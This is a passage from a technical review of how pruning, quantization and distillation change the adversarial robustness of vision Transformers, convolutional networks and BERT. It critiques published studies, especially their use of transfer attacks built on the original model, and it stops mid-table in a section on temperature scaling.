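An attacker who changes the input by 0.1 along that direction changes the layer's output by 0.99. The same change produces only 0.08 in any of the other three perpendicular directions, and 0.5 in every direction in the even layer. The concentrated layer is more fragile only against an attacker who searches for its sensitive direction. Random noise would not reveal the difference, because the root-mean-square amplification over all directions is 5 for both layers. That average depends only on the overall size and the number of directions.

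Neuron compressibility has a similar effect on L-infinity attacks. An attacker who may change every input value by the same small amount can match the sign of each change to the sign of the corresponding weight in one neuron. That neuron's output then moves by the sum of its absolute weights times the permitted change. If a few neurons hold most of the weight, their sums are large, so the attack can move their outputs further.

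The amplification accumulates across layers only if one layer's sensitive output direction aligns with the next layer's sensitive input direction. Barsbey and colleagues included this alignment in a bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. In a test on handwritten digits, the bound was about ten times too high but correlated strongly (0.947) with the robustness gap, the rise in the network's average error under attack.

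That test used only a small fully connected network with two hidden layers and two classes, and it varied only the rank of the layers. The proof also covers only fully connected networks with ReLU activations, not attention, so conclusions about Transformers depend on experiments.

### Experiments on vision Transformers

Barsbey and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that encourages a model to concentrate its weight in a few rows. They then attacked the model with AutoPGD, a white-box version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. For most models without full adversarial training, they used an L-infinity limit of 2/255 instead of the usual 8/255, which would have left no accuracy to compare. One ordinary vision Transformer kept 11.1% accuracy at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

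The table shows two Transformers already trained on ImageNet. The vision Transformer (ViT) was then fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10, and the Swin model on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Penalty strength | ViT, unaltered | ViT, attacked | Swin, unaltered | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
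| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The results are clearest for Swin, which lost 30.1 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy at the strongest penalty. The ViT also became less accurate on unaltered images, but that explains only a small part of its decline in robust accuracy. The attack turned about 58% of the ViT's correct answers into errors without the penalty and about 87% with the strongest one. With weak penalties, both models lost only one to three points.

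Stronger penalties also reduced the robustness of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a trained CLIP model with the penalty on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, and tested it on ImageNet. The model classified each photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. Developers often reuse such models for new tasks, so a short round of fine-tuning for compressibility could carry the weakness into those tasks.

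An experiment with a convolutional ResNet-18 supports this concern. Barsbey and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-100 with the penalty, then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one on CIFAR-10. The new classifier was less robust when the frozen layers were more compressible.

Adversarial training raised robustness at every level of compressibility, but more compressible models were still less robust. On ResNet-18, a standard version of the penalty that also shrinks the weights raised robustness slightly at very low strengths, but at higher strengths the effect of concentration outweighed this gain.

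Compressibility also exposed models to *universal perturbations*, single patterns that cause errors when added to many different images. To separate the effect of concentration from that of overall weight, Barsbey and colleagues trained one series of fully connected networks with increasingly concentrated rows and a fixed overall weight, and a second with increasing overall weight and without the penalty. Both series became easier to fool with changes designed for each image, but only the concentrated networks became more vulnerable to universal patterns. ResNet-18 behaved the same way. This fits the idea that a model has a few sensitive directions that don't depend on the image. In practice, an attacker can reuse one universal pattern without new queries.

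### Can a black-box attacker find the sensitive directions?

AutoPGD uses gradients, so its success does not show that an attacker without them would do as well. Barsbey and colleagues ran two black-box checks, neither on a Transformer. In the first, they repeated their ResNet-18 experiments with Square Attack, and robustness again fell as compressibility rose. FGSM and AutoAttack gave the same pattern, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain it.

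The second check followed an attack step by step on a network with one hidden layer. PGD aligned its change with one very strong singular direction within six steps. A black-box attack using natural evolution strategies reached the same direction after about 200 steps, each of which takes many queries. Most of the random changes it tries have only a small component along this direction, but that component has a large effect on the error, so it dominates their weighted average.

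The demonstration traces only one image, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it works. The mechanism still matters for testing, because a concentrated model gives a score-based attacker a stronger signal, as long as its confidence scores respond to the input. An evenly spread model could look more robust under a small query budget partly because its weak points take longer to find.

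### A compressible model may not be a compressed one

The penalty makes a model easier to prune, but in most of these experiments Barsbey and colleagues attacked the models without pruning them, so that the choice of pruning method wouldn't affect the comparison. The tables therefore show the robustness lost by preparing a model for pruning, not by pruning it.

Removing the weakest parts of a layer leaves its strongest direction in place. Reducing the concentrated layer above to its largest singular value leaves the worst-case amplification at 9.9, and keeping two of the even layer's four singular values leaves it at 5. Deleting the smallest rows likewise leaves the largest row sum unchanged. In this account, a compressed model has the same weakness as the original. It may still be less robust, because pruning can also shrink the gap between classes or, when it leaves scattered zeros, make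 a matrix stretch some inputs more.

Barsbey and colleagues also tested actual pruning. They adversarially trained two ResNet-18 models, one with the penalty and one without, and removed filters from both. The penalized model never matched the unpruned, unpenalized one in accuracy or robustness. But as they removed more filters, the unpenalized model's performance collapsed, while the penalized model's declined considerably less.

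The answer therefore depends on the comparison. If both models must be small, the compressible one is more robust at high pruning levels, but compressibility reduces robustness if the original model can stay at full size. A paper that reported only the first comparison could easily suggest that sparsity protects a model.

Barsbey and colleagues preserved more accuracy and robustness at the same level of pruning by combining two changes to the procedure. First, they removed filters from each layer until the discarded share of weight reached a common value of ε, instead of removing the same fraction of filters from every layer. Second, they evened out the sizes of the largest filters during training, which lowers the spread β. They doubt that such measures can remove the danger entirely, and they suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation.

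### Choosing weights under attack

Another approach is to make robustness part of the decision about which weights to remove. Pruning by size assumes that small weights are unimportant, but a small weight might matter a great deal when the input is adversarial. *HYDRA* replaces this assumption with a search:

1. The engineer trains a full-size network on adversarial examples.
2. Every weight receives an importance score, which starts in proportion to the weight itself.
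3. The engineer runs the network on adversarial examples using only the weights with the largest scores, for instance the top 10%.
4. The error on these examples determines how to adjust the scores, including those of the weights that were switched off. The weights themselves stay fixed.
5. After 20 passes through the training data, the engineer deletes the weights with the lowest scores and fine-tunes the remaining ones on adversarial examples.

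The choice in step 3 is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. The search therefore passes gradients through that step unchanged, as attackers do with rounding. A weight that is switched off can return if its score rises enough.

In an invented example, an engineer must keep two of four weights: 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Pruning by size keeps 0.9 and −0.4. If the network makes fewer errors under attack when it uses 0.3, that weight's score rises above the score of −0.4, and the search keeps 0.9 and 0.3.

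The starting scores were crucial. With random ones, the search produced networks no better than those pruned by size, except at 99%, where they were slightly more robust. The table gives results for VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered images, then under PGD with a limit of 8/255. The original network scored 82.7% and 51.9%.

| Weights removed | Pruned by size | HYDRA | Sparse network trained from scratch |
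|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

HYDRA beat both alternatives at every level, but no compressed network matched the original. The gap was similar under AutoAttack, a stronger test, which reduced the original to 48.3% and the network with 95% of its weights removed to 44.8%, a difference of 3.5 points instead of 3.2. The attacks therefore seem to have worked about equally well on both networks, which is necessary for a fair comparison.

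There were exceptions, such as a wider network on SVHN whose accuracy under PGD rose from 60.1% to 62.8% after it lost 90% of its weights. Another experiment in *HYDRA* suggests that this gain came from the choice of which weights to remove, rather than from sparsity itself. A VGG-16 with ordinary training had 0% robust accuracy, but it reached 43.5% under PGD after the search switched off half its weights and left the others unchanged.

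Choosing which weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. A network pruned this way gets extra training against attacks, first while the weights are chosen and again during fine-tuning. If it is more robust than the original network, the extra training may be the reason. A fair control would give the original network the same additional training without removing any weights.

### S2AP and the first adversarially pruned vision Transformer

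A search over scores can be unstable. If the cutoff is 0.500, lowering a weight's score from 0.501 to 0.499 removes it from the network. With millions of weights near the cutoff, small changes in the scores can produce a noticeably different network.

Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tried to make the selection steadier. Before each update, they shift all the scores slightly in the direction that most increases the error under attack. Each layer's shift is limited to a fixed proportion of the size of its scores. They compute the update using the shifted scores, apply it and then remove the shift. This should favour selections that still work when the scores change slightly. During fine-tuning, they do the same with the surviving weights. The method adds roughly 15% to the computing time of the pruning stage.

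They applied S2AP to HYDRA and tested it on a small vision Transformer for CIFAR-10. The model has eight layers with six heads each, vectors of 384 numbers and patches of 4 × 4 pixels. They pruned individual weights in every linear layer except the final classifier and attacked the pruned model with AutoAttack at 8/255. They describe this as the first work on adversarial pruning to include vision Transformers.

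| Weights removed | HYDRA, attacked | With S2AP, attacked | HYDRA, unaltered | With S2AP, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.45% | 27.85% | 63.93% | 64.53% |
| 40% | 25.27% | 26.32% | 63.89% | 64.08% |
| 50% | 24.71% | 25.86% | 63.02% | 63.87% |

Pruning with S2AP gave between 1.05 and 1.40 points more robust accuracy than pruning without it, and slightly better accuracy on unaltered images. Robustness declined as more weights were removed, but Piras and colleagues give no result for the unpruned Transformer, so their results don't show whether pruning itself helped or hurt.

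Even the small advantage has more than one possible cause. S2AP changes both how weights are selected and how the network is fine-tuned. On convolutional networks, Piras and colleagues also measured robustness before fine-tuning, and S2AP's selection was usually better. They don't report that measurement for the Transformer. They also chose the limit on the shift that gave the highest robust accuracy, which could favour S2AP slightly. The Transformer results have no error bars, unlike the main convolutional ones.

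AutoAttack includes one black-box method, Square Attack, so this test wasn't purely white-box. But the published figure is for all of AutoAttack's methods combined, and doesn't show how the pruned Transformer would have performed against a black-box attack alone.

The convolutional results do include unpruned networks. On CIFAR-10, an unpruned ResNet-18 reached 49.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. It reached 50.34% after S2AP removed 90% of its weights in combination with HARP, which also learns how much to prune in each layer. The pruned network had trained for 120 more epochs, so the extra point is weak evidence that sparsity helps. On ImageNet, an unpruned ResNet-50 reached 36.82%. HYDRA with S2AP kept 31.11% after removing 80% of the weights and 12.67% after removing 99%. In both cases S2AP gained less than two points over plain HYDRA, far less than the accuracy lost to pruning.

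### The effects of sparsity, structure and fine-tuning

Models vary widely in how much pruning they tolerate. With HYDRA, VGG-16 lost 2.4 points of robust accuracy when 90% of its weights were pruned. The small vision Transformer lost 1.7 points as pruning rose from 20% to 50%. The models, training and attacks differ too much for a precise comparison, but it would be risky to assume that a Transformer can lose 90% of its weights with as little harm to robustness as a convolutional network. Larger networks may tolerate more pruning. In *HYDRA*, a very wide convolutional network lost only 0.3 points at 90%.

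Robustness can depend more on what is pruned than on how much. With half its filters removed, VGG-16 had 38.0% robust accuracy when HYDRA chose the filters and 34.7% when they were chosen by size. With 99% of its individual weights removed by HYDRA, it had 41.7%. Removing individual weights is thus much less harmful than removing filters, but it often saves no time on ordinary chips.

According to the theory of Barsbey and colleagues, scattered zeros can counteract some of the harm from concentrated neurons. For example, a neuron with the weights 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same overall size as one with 2, 0, 0 and 0, since the squares add up to 4 in both. But the absolute weights add up to 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so an L-infinity attacker can shift the second neuron's weighted sum only half as far. In experiments on small fully connected networks, a penalty that encouraged scattered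 zeros offset the damage from concentrated rows under L-infinity attacks, but did not help against L2 attacks on networks with concentrated singular values. Whether sparsity looks helpful can therefore depend on which distance measure the tester chose.

No study has compared these effects on a Transformer. Barsbey and colleagues concentrated whole rows without removing them, while Piras and colleagues removed single weights. Neither group compared removing single weights with removing whole heads or channels in the same model.

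The effect of fine-tuning is the hardest to separate from that of pruning. Fine-tuning restores accuracy, and the early studies that found pruning beneficial all included it. But when Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and then fine-tuned it, robust accuracy fell much faster than ordinary accuracy as they pruned more. This happened even when they fine-tuned on adversarial examples, so fine-tuning can itself make a model less robust. HYDRA and S2AP also fine-tune on adversarial examples and keep most of the robustness at moderate sparsity, but they first use adversarial examples to choose what to prune, and they remove individual weights rather than whole filters. Experiments that separately vary the selection method, the pruning structure and the fine-tuning could show which of these differences matters, but nobody seems to have run them on vision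 Transformers.

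## Can attacks built on the original model measure the compressed one?

Attacking each compressed version of a model separately is slow, and a quantized version may have no usable gradients. Many researchers therefore attack the original model once, save the altered inputs and feed them to each compressed version. This is a transfer attack with the original as the surrogate, and on its own it can't show how robust the compressed model is.

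Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, distinguished three set-ups, each matching a real attacker. Someone who buys a device can attack the compressed model inside it directly. Someone who knows which public model a company compressed can build adversarial examples on that model and try them on the device. Someone who owns the device can also build examples on its compressed model and use them against the full-size version on the company's servers. Testing the compressed model with attacks built on the original covers only the attacker who starts from the public model.

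### A boundary that has moved

Suppose an original model classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly and its compressed version classifies 88% correctly. A tester builds adversarial examples on each model and tries both sets on both models. The invented results below show each model's accuracy under attack.

| | Tested on the original | Tested on the compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Built on the original | 20% | 65% |
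| Built on the compressed model | 66% | 19% |

A tester who uses only examples built on the original model (top row) sees accuracy rise from 20% on the original to 65% on the compressed model, and may conclude that compression made the model much more robust. Using only examples built on the compressed model (bottom row) would suggest the reverse. Testing each model on examples built on itself gives accuracies of 20% and 19%, so compression made almost no difference to robustness.

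For example, suppose the original model changes its label for an image if the first pixel value rises by 0.3, while the compressed model changes its label if the second value rises by the same amount. An attacker who has only the original raises the first value, and the compressed model still labels the image correctly. Raising the second value by 0.3 would fool it, so compression has moved the decision boundary without moving it further from the image.

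The 65% in the table is still a valid upper bound on the compressed model's robust accuracy, but it is a much looser bound than the 20% for the original model, because the attack was built for the original.

Attackers can also exploit differences between the two models' decision boundaries. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) built images that fooled a compressed network but that the original still classified correctly, so a company that checks suspicious inputs on the original would miss them.

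Two models' decision boundaries can differ even when neither is compressed. Zhao and colleagues trained the same small digit classifier twice from different random starting weights, then attacked one with DeepFool, a white-box method that makes very small changes to the input. Of the resulting examples, 7% fooled the other. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 60%.

### The 2022 study of compressed vision Transformers

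Parekh and colleagues modelled their experiments on those of Zhao and colleagues, but used DeiT vision Transformers and ImageNet. They built attacks using the original model and tested them on compressed versions, then did the reverse. The table gives the size of each saved model in megabytes.

| Version | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 85 | 331 |
| Distilled | 23 | not given | 334 |
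| Weight sharing with distillation (Mini-DeiT) | 12 | 44 | 169 |
| 8-bit quantization | 6.4 | 23 | 89 |

The distilled models are slightly larger than the originals, so attacking them tests a training method rather than compression. Parekh and colleagues also tested three "pruned" models, but these keep all their weights and drop tokens instead. A small added network chooses which tokens to discard at several layers. Keep rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 cut the computation per image from 4.6 billion operations to 2.9, 2.4 and 1.9 billion, and at the lowest rate the model processed 2,527 images per second instead of 1,338. These results therefore can't show whether removing weights makes a Transformer more robust.

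Parekh and colleagues tested the quantized models only with weak black-box attacks: rotations and shifts, "salt and pepper" noise (scattered black or white pixels) and blended random noise. They call vision Transformers secure against rotations and shifts, but their search was too limited to support such a broad claim.

They found the quantized models easier to fool than the originals. Examples built on a quantized model also fooled the original more often than the reverse. They attribute this asymmetry to 8-bit models being more robust, so that an attack has to be stronger to succeed on them. This is plausible for attacks that add noise only until the first error, because attacking a model that tolerates more noise will produce noisier images, which are more likely to fool another model. But it conflicts with their finding that the quantized models were easier to fool.

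For token dropping, they used a white-box attack that computes a universal perturbation. They report that the "pruned" models were more sensitive to attacks than the original, yet conclude that high sparsity makes attacks less effective. Both statements can be true if the first refers to direct attacks and the second to attacks transferred from the original model. Adversarial examples built on the original transferred well to these models, but less so as the models dropped more tokens. A reader who sees only the conclusion could mistake this weaker transfer for robustness.

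The weight-sharing models were harder to fool than the original and distilled ones at all three sizes, even though adversarial examples built on the original transferred very well to them. Parekh and colleagues suggest that a distilled model learns from the original's scores and so shares its weaknesses. Weight sharing and distillation changed together in Mini-DeiT, so the experiment can't show which one made it harder to fool.

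Parekh's later essay on the work, *Pruned but Not Protected*, gives a simpler account that differs from the paper. It says that compression preserves or increases vulnerability, omitting the better results for weight sharing. It also describes the pruning as removing small weights and mentions 4-bit quantization, but the paper tested token dropping and 8-bit quantization. The essay claims that compression first removes or degrades the attention heads that matter most for robustness because they have the most parameters. The paper contains no experiment on individual heads, and all the heads in a standard Transformer like DeiT have the same number of parameters. The essay's advice to test the compressed model separately and include transfer attacks from the original is still sound.

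### Pruning that defeats only the transferred examples

The clearest case against the shortcut comes from O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*. Greedy adversarial pruning removes the weights that seem to contribute most to errors under attack:

1. The engineer uses PGD to build adversarial examples on the original network from its training images.
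2. Each weight θ<sub>n</sub> gets the score

$$s(\theta_n) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{\partial L(\theta, x_{adv}, y)}{\partial \theta_n}$$

   where *L* is the network's error on the adversarial example.
3. The engineer deletes the weights with the lowest scores, then fine-tunes the network for 40 passes through the data.

A low score means that raising the weight would increase the error, so the method treats that weight as harmful. The rule is crude, because setting a negative weight to zero also raises the weight and can therefore increase the error.

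O'Brien Weiss and colleagues pruned four convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, keeping between half and one thirty-second of the weights. When they ranked weights across the whole network, the pruned versions classified adversarial examples built on the original network almost as accurately as unaltered images, at every level of pruning. But under direct attack with the same perturbation limit of 8/255, none of the pruning methods kept enough accuracy to count as a defence. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues conclude that their method shifts the decision boundaries around the known adversarial examples but doesn't eliminate such examples altogether.

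The method had an advantage in the transfer test because both the pruning and the test used adversarial examples made by attacking the original model on its training images. But random pruning, which used no adversarial examples, also gave high accuracy on transferred examples at low compression. Apparently, disturbing the network is enough to make many transferred examples fail.

With nearly all the pruning methods, accuracy on transferred examples first rose and then fell as the networks became smaller. Accuracy under direct attacks showed no consistent trend. A tester who used only transferred examples would have concluded that moderate pruning makes these networks more robust.

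O'Brien Weiss and colleagues report that networks quantized to 8 bits were usually slightly more robust than the full-precision networks, but they built the attacks with gradients from the full-precision networks. Even their "direct" attack on a quantized network was therefore a transfer attack, and imperfect transfer could explain the small gain.

### A benchmark that found pruning neutral

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested pruned models only with attacks built on the unpruned originals. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four convolutional networks and used seven attacks. Accuracy under attack usually changed little, and they concluded that pruning does not undermine robustness.

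Many of their attacks were too strong to reveal a difference. They set the limit for PGD at 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. The unpruned ResNet-50 kept 7.8% accuracy, and the versions pruned by one common criterion kept between 7.1% and 8.3%. These results are all below random guessing, so they can't show which model is more robust. The Carlini and Wagner attack, limited to ten steps, was too weak. It left the unpruned network at 68.3%, compared with 78.1% on unaltered images. DeepFool is more informative. It left the unpruned network at 37.1% and the pruned ones between 33.8% and 40.4%, which fits their conclusion better.

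One odd exception came from another pruning criterion. Removing 10% of the filters from a DenseNet raised its accuracy under AutoPGD from 4.5% to 18.6%, but removing 20% left it at 3.9%. Only a direct attack on the first pruned network could show whether it was more robust or its decision boundary had merely moved. The pruned networks had also received extra training, which made many of them more accurate than the originals on unaltered images.

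The benchmark shows that an attacker with access to the public original model can often fool a pruned version of it, but it can't establish that the two models are equally robust.

### Nearly equal robustness, different transfer

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured both direct attacks and transfer. They used small convolutional networks, not Transformers, that read electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) and classify which of four movements a person is imagining. To compare transfer with direct attack, they defined transfer efficiency as

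$$TE = \frac{A_{clean} - A_{transfer}}{A_{clean} - A_{direct}}$$

where all three accuracies belong to the model under test. A value of 1 means that the transferred examples do as much damage as a direct attack. The table gives their results for a network called EEGNet under PGD.

| Version | Unaltered signals | Direct attack | TE, original to compressed | TE, compressed to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
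| Original | 57.39% | 22.83% | – | – |
| 50% of weights pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| 8-bit, post-training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 57.45% | 22.52% | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Direct attacks fooled all four versions about equally often, but pruning made attacks transfer less well in both directions, while quantization hardly affected transfer. For the pruned network, the formula gives an accuracy of about 24.9% on transferred examples, compared with 23.6% under direct attack. The difference is small, but transfer was weaker for all nine people in the data. The effect was larger on a second network, where pruning reduced transfer efficiency to about 0.90 in both directions.

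Rehman and Shafique explain this by comparing gradients. On EEGNet, the cosine similarity between the original and compressed models' gradients was 0.921 after pruning and 0.998 after post-training quantization. The signs of the gradients agreed on 86.1% of input values after pruning and 98.6% after quantization.

The signs matter because PGD moves each input value up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In a hypothetical example, the original model's gradient is positive for three input values, while the pruned model's gradients are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1. An attacker using the original raises all three values by one small unit, which increases the pruned model's error by 0.8 units, compared with 1.0 if all the signs were correct. One wrong sign in three reduces the effect by only a fifth because it falls on the smallest gradient. Something similar may explain why disagreement on 14%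 of the signs reduced transfer so little.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across compression methods. Within a single method, attacks did not consistently transfer less well for people whose data gave less similar gradients. Rehman and Shafique don't present the link as causal.

They also found that transfer efficiency approaches 1 as attacks get stronger, because direct and transferred examples both push accuracy towards its minimum. This could explain much of Vora and colleagues' neutral result.

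Accuracy on unaltered inputs matters too. EEGNet with 70% of its weights removed scored 24.01% under direct attack, the highest of any version in the table, but only 25.96% on unaltered signals. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the model had almost no accuracy above chance for an attack to reduce.

### What transfer tests are good for

A transfer test measures a real danger when the attacker has access to only one of the two models. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial examples built on moderately pruned convolutional networks also fooled the original networks, so a weakness found in a cheap device could affect other products based on the same model. Examples built on very sparse networks transferred poorly, but those networks had also lost much of their accuracy on unaltered inputs.

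Transfer attacks can also expose gradient masking or a failed direct attack. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (*Breaking TinyML*, 2026) attacked a small 8-bit convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They sent it 50,000 images, trained a full-precision surrogate on the labels it returned, and ran PGD on the surrogate. They compared the results with those of direct attacks in a 2024 study of the same kind of network. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

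| Attack | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO (scores) | 87.5% → 87.5% | 88.3% → 24.7% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity (scores) | 87.5% → 82.3% | 88.3% → 6.1% |
| Boundary Attack (labels) | 87.5% → 6.5% | 88.3% → 7.7% |
| PGD on the surrogate (transfer) | 85.3% → 38.0% | 84.8% → 40.2% |

The transferred examples fooled the full-precision and 8-bit networks about equally often, even though quantization looks like a strong defence when judged by the score-based attacks, ZOO and Square Attack. This suggests that rounding had hidden the signal that score-based attacks follow. Boundary Attack also fooled the 8-bit network, though with larger changes than it made on the full-precision one. The attacks used different limits, so their success rates can't rank them, but the transferred examples, with a limit of 8/255, revealed many errors that ZOO and Square Attack had missed.

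Huckelberry and colleagues' attack reduced the full-precision network's accuracy almost as much as the 8-bit version's, so their figures don't support their claim that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The two networks differed in their response to the score-based attacks, which worked badly on the 8-bit version.

Transfer attacks don't always find more errors than direct ones. On a second task, deciding whether a picture contains a person, the best transfer attack reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%, while Square Attack with an L2 limit reduced it from 91.0% to 64.6%. The surrogate may be a poor match for the target, so a transfer attack that does worse than a direct one doesn't rule out gradient masking.

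## Why did quantized BERT models look several times more robust?

Post-training quantization, which here rounds a trained model to 8 bits, seemed to make BERT about five times as robust. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT-base in several ways and attacked each version with TextFooler, a score-based attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. On MultiNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, accuracy under attack was 8.1% for the original model and 40.2% for the quantized version.

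| Version of BERT | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy under attack | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 8.1% | 89.6 |
| 8-bit, post-training | 80.7% | 40.2% | 91.6 |
| 8-bit, post-training, then fine-tuned | 82.9% | 7.1% | 84.5 |
| 8-bit, post-training, then distilled from the original | 84.1% | 7.5% | 86.1 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 83.4% | 6.8% | 82.7 |
| 45% of attention heads pruned | 80.9% | 9.1% | 90.5 |
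| Heads pruned, then distilled | 84.2% | 8.3% | 90.5 |
| Heads pruned, distilled, then 8-bit post-training | 80.8% | 38.4% | 90.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.4% | 5.9% | 80.8 |

The attack turned about 90% of the original model's correct answers into errors, but only about 50% of the quantized model's. Repeated runs differed by about 0.1 points, so chance can't explain the gap. On SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, post-training quantization raised accuracy under attack from 7.5% to 26.5%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.0% to 90.1%.

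The gain appeared only when rounding came last, so low precision alone doesn't explain it. Three other versions in the table also use 8 bits but had some training during or after the rounding, and all three were slightly less robust than the original. Rounding last raised the pruned and distilled model from 8.3% to 38.4%, and a distilled six-layer version of BERT from 8.0% to 36.5%. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend quantizing as the final step when speed and robustness matter.

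The average query count should have risen by much more than two, given how many more attacks failed. TextFooler abandons an attack only after trying substitutes for every word in its ranking, so a failed attack usually takes more queries than a successful one. Xu and colleagues define the query count as the number of queries made to complete the attack, so the average may leave out failed attacks.

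### Does rounding act as regularization?

Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as *regularization*, meaning that it keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. On this view, the original model relies on accidental details of its training texts, rounding removes these details from the model, and fine-tuning lets the model learn them again.

Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. A model that overfits does worse on new texts, but fine-tuning the rounded model raised its accuracy on test texts from 80.7% to 82.9%. Pruning 45% of the attention heads lowered accuracy about as much as rounding did, yet it raised accuracy under attack by only one point.

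A narrower version of the idea could still be right. Some details may help the model on ordinary texts but also give an attacker something to exploit. Losing them would make the model less accurate and more robust, and fine-tuning would reverse both changes. If so, the model should also be more robust to other attacks, but Xu and colleagues used only TextFooler.

### A test that may have used borrowed examples

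Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, reported similar gains with three attacks. They quantized BERT and DistilBERT to 8 bits after training and tested them on SST-2 and on Emotion, a set of tweets labeled by the emotion they express. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than one point. Each cell below gives accuracy under attack for the original model, then the quantized one.

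| Model and dataset | TextFooler | PSO | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 5.99% → 27.00% | 6.96% → 16.04% | 12.00% → 55.70% |
| BERT, Emotion | 2.00% → 19.90% | 7.78% → 13.53% | 6.90% → 29.30% |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 3.69% → 26.95% | 6.96% → 16.54% | 14.20% → 45.50% |
| DistilBERT, Emotion | 1.51% → 15.71% | 5.66% → 9.74% | 5.40% → 27.30% |

Their description of the procedure suggests a transfer test. They write that they generated the adversarial examples first and then used them as inputs to both the quantized and the original models. They don't name the model they attacked to generate the examples, but the original model's very low accuracy suggests that it was the original. One of their printed examples also fits this reading. BERT classified the altered review "practically of the direction, though, this is a refreshfully novel twit" as negative, while the quantized model classified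 it as positive, the correct label for the unaltered review.

A transfer test could produce such a gain without any change in robustness, because these attackers stop as soon as the label changes. Suppose an attacker swaps two words and BERT's score for the correct label falls from 0.93 to 0.47. The attack ends there, just past the decision boundary. If rounding raises the score by 0.05, the quantized model gives the correct label 0.52 and classifies the same text correctly. An attacker run directly on the quantized model would have gone on to swap a third word.

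Rounding tends to change the answers a model was unsure about. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports that post-training quantization most easily changes the low-confidence predictions of convolutional networks. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) found in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* that 4-bit quantization mostly affected inputs on which the full-precision model already had low confidence. An attack that stops at the decision boundary produces inputs on which the model has low confidence.

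The PWWS result on SST-2 is especially suggestive. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 94.12% to 12.00%, fooling it on about 82% of the texts. The quantized model's accuracy was 43.7 points higher, so it classified roughly half of those texts correctly. This is about what we would expect if the texts lay so close to the decision boundary that rounding pushed them to either side at random.

One reason to doubt this is that Xu and colleagues measured 26.5% for quantized BERT under TextFooler on SST-2, almost the same as the 27.00% in the table, even though they probably attacked each version directly. Their query counts differ between versions, which would not happen if every model had received the same examples. Transferred examples should also have fooled DistilBERT less often than the original, but DistilBERT did worse. So either the two similar figures are a coincidence, or Neshaei and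 colleagues also attacked the quantized models directly and described it unclearly. In either case, transfer can't explain the gain Xu and colleagues found.

Neshaei and colleagues also conclude that quantization protects BERT better than adversarial training does. On MR, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 5.25% for the original model, 18.70% after adversarial training and 41.65% after quantization. This comparison is unfair if the quantized model was tested on examples built on the original while the adversarially trained model was attacked directly. Neshaei and colleagues explain the gain by saying that lower precision makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input. That conflicts with the results of Xu and colleagues, whose 8-bit models, trained after rounding, became no more robust.

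### Scores that give the attacker no direction

Nearly flat confidence scores can also defeat a direct attack. Raina and colleagues measured how much this matters by using a *temperature* *T*, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P(c\mid x;T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Here *l*<sub>c</sub> is the logit of class *c*. A temperature below 1 pushes the highest score towards 1, and a temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together. Changing the temperature never changes the predicted labels, so an altered text that fools the model at one temperature fools it at every temperature, and the model's true robustness stays the same.

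The information available to the attacker changes. In an invented example with two classes, the correct class's logit is 6 higher than the other's. Deleting "dull" from the text reduces this gap to 3, and deleting "plot" reduces it to 5. The table shows how much the correct class's score falls after each deletion when scores are stored as 32-bit numbers.

| Temperature | Score for the full text | Drop without "dull" | Drop without "plot" |
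|---|---|---|---|
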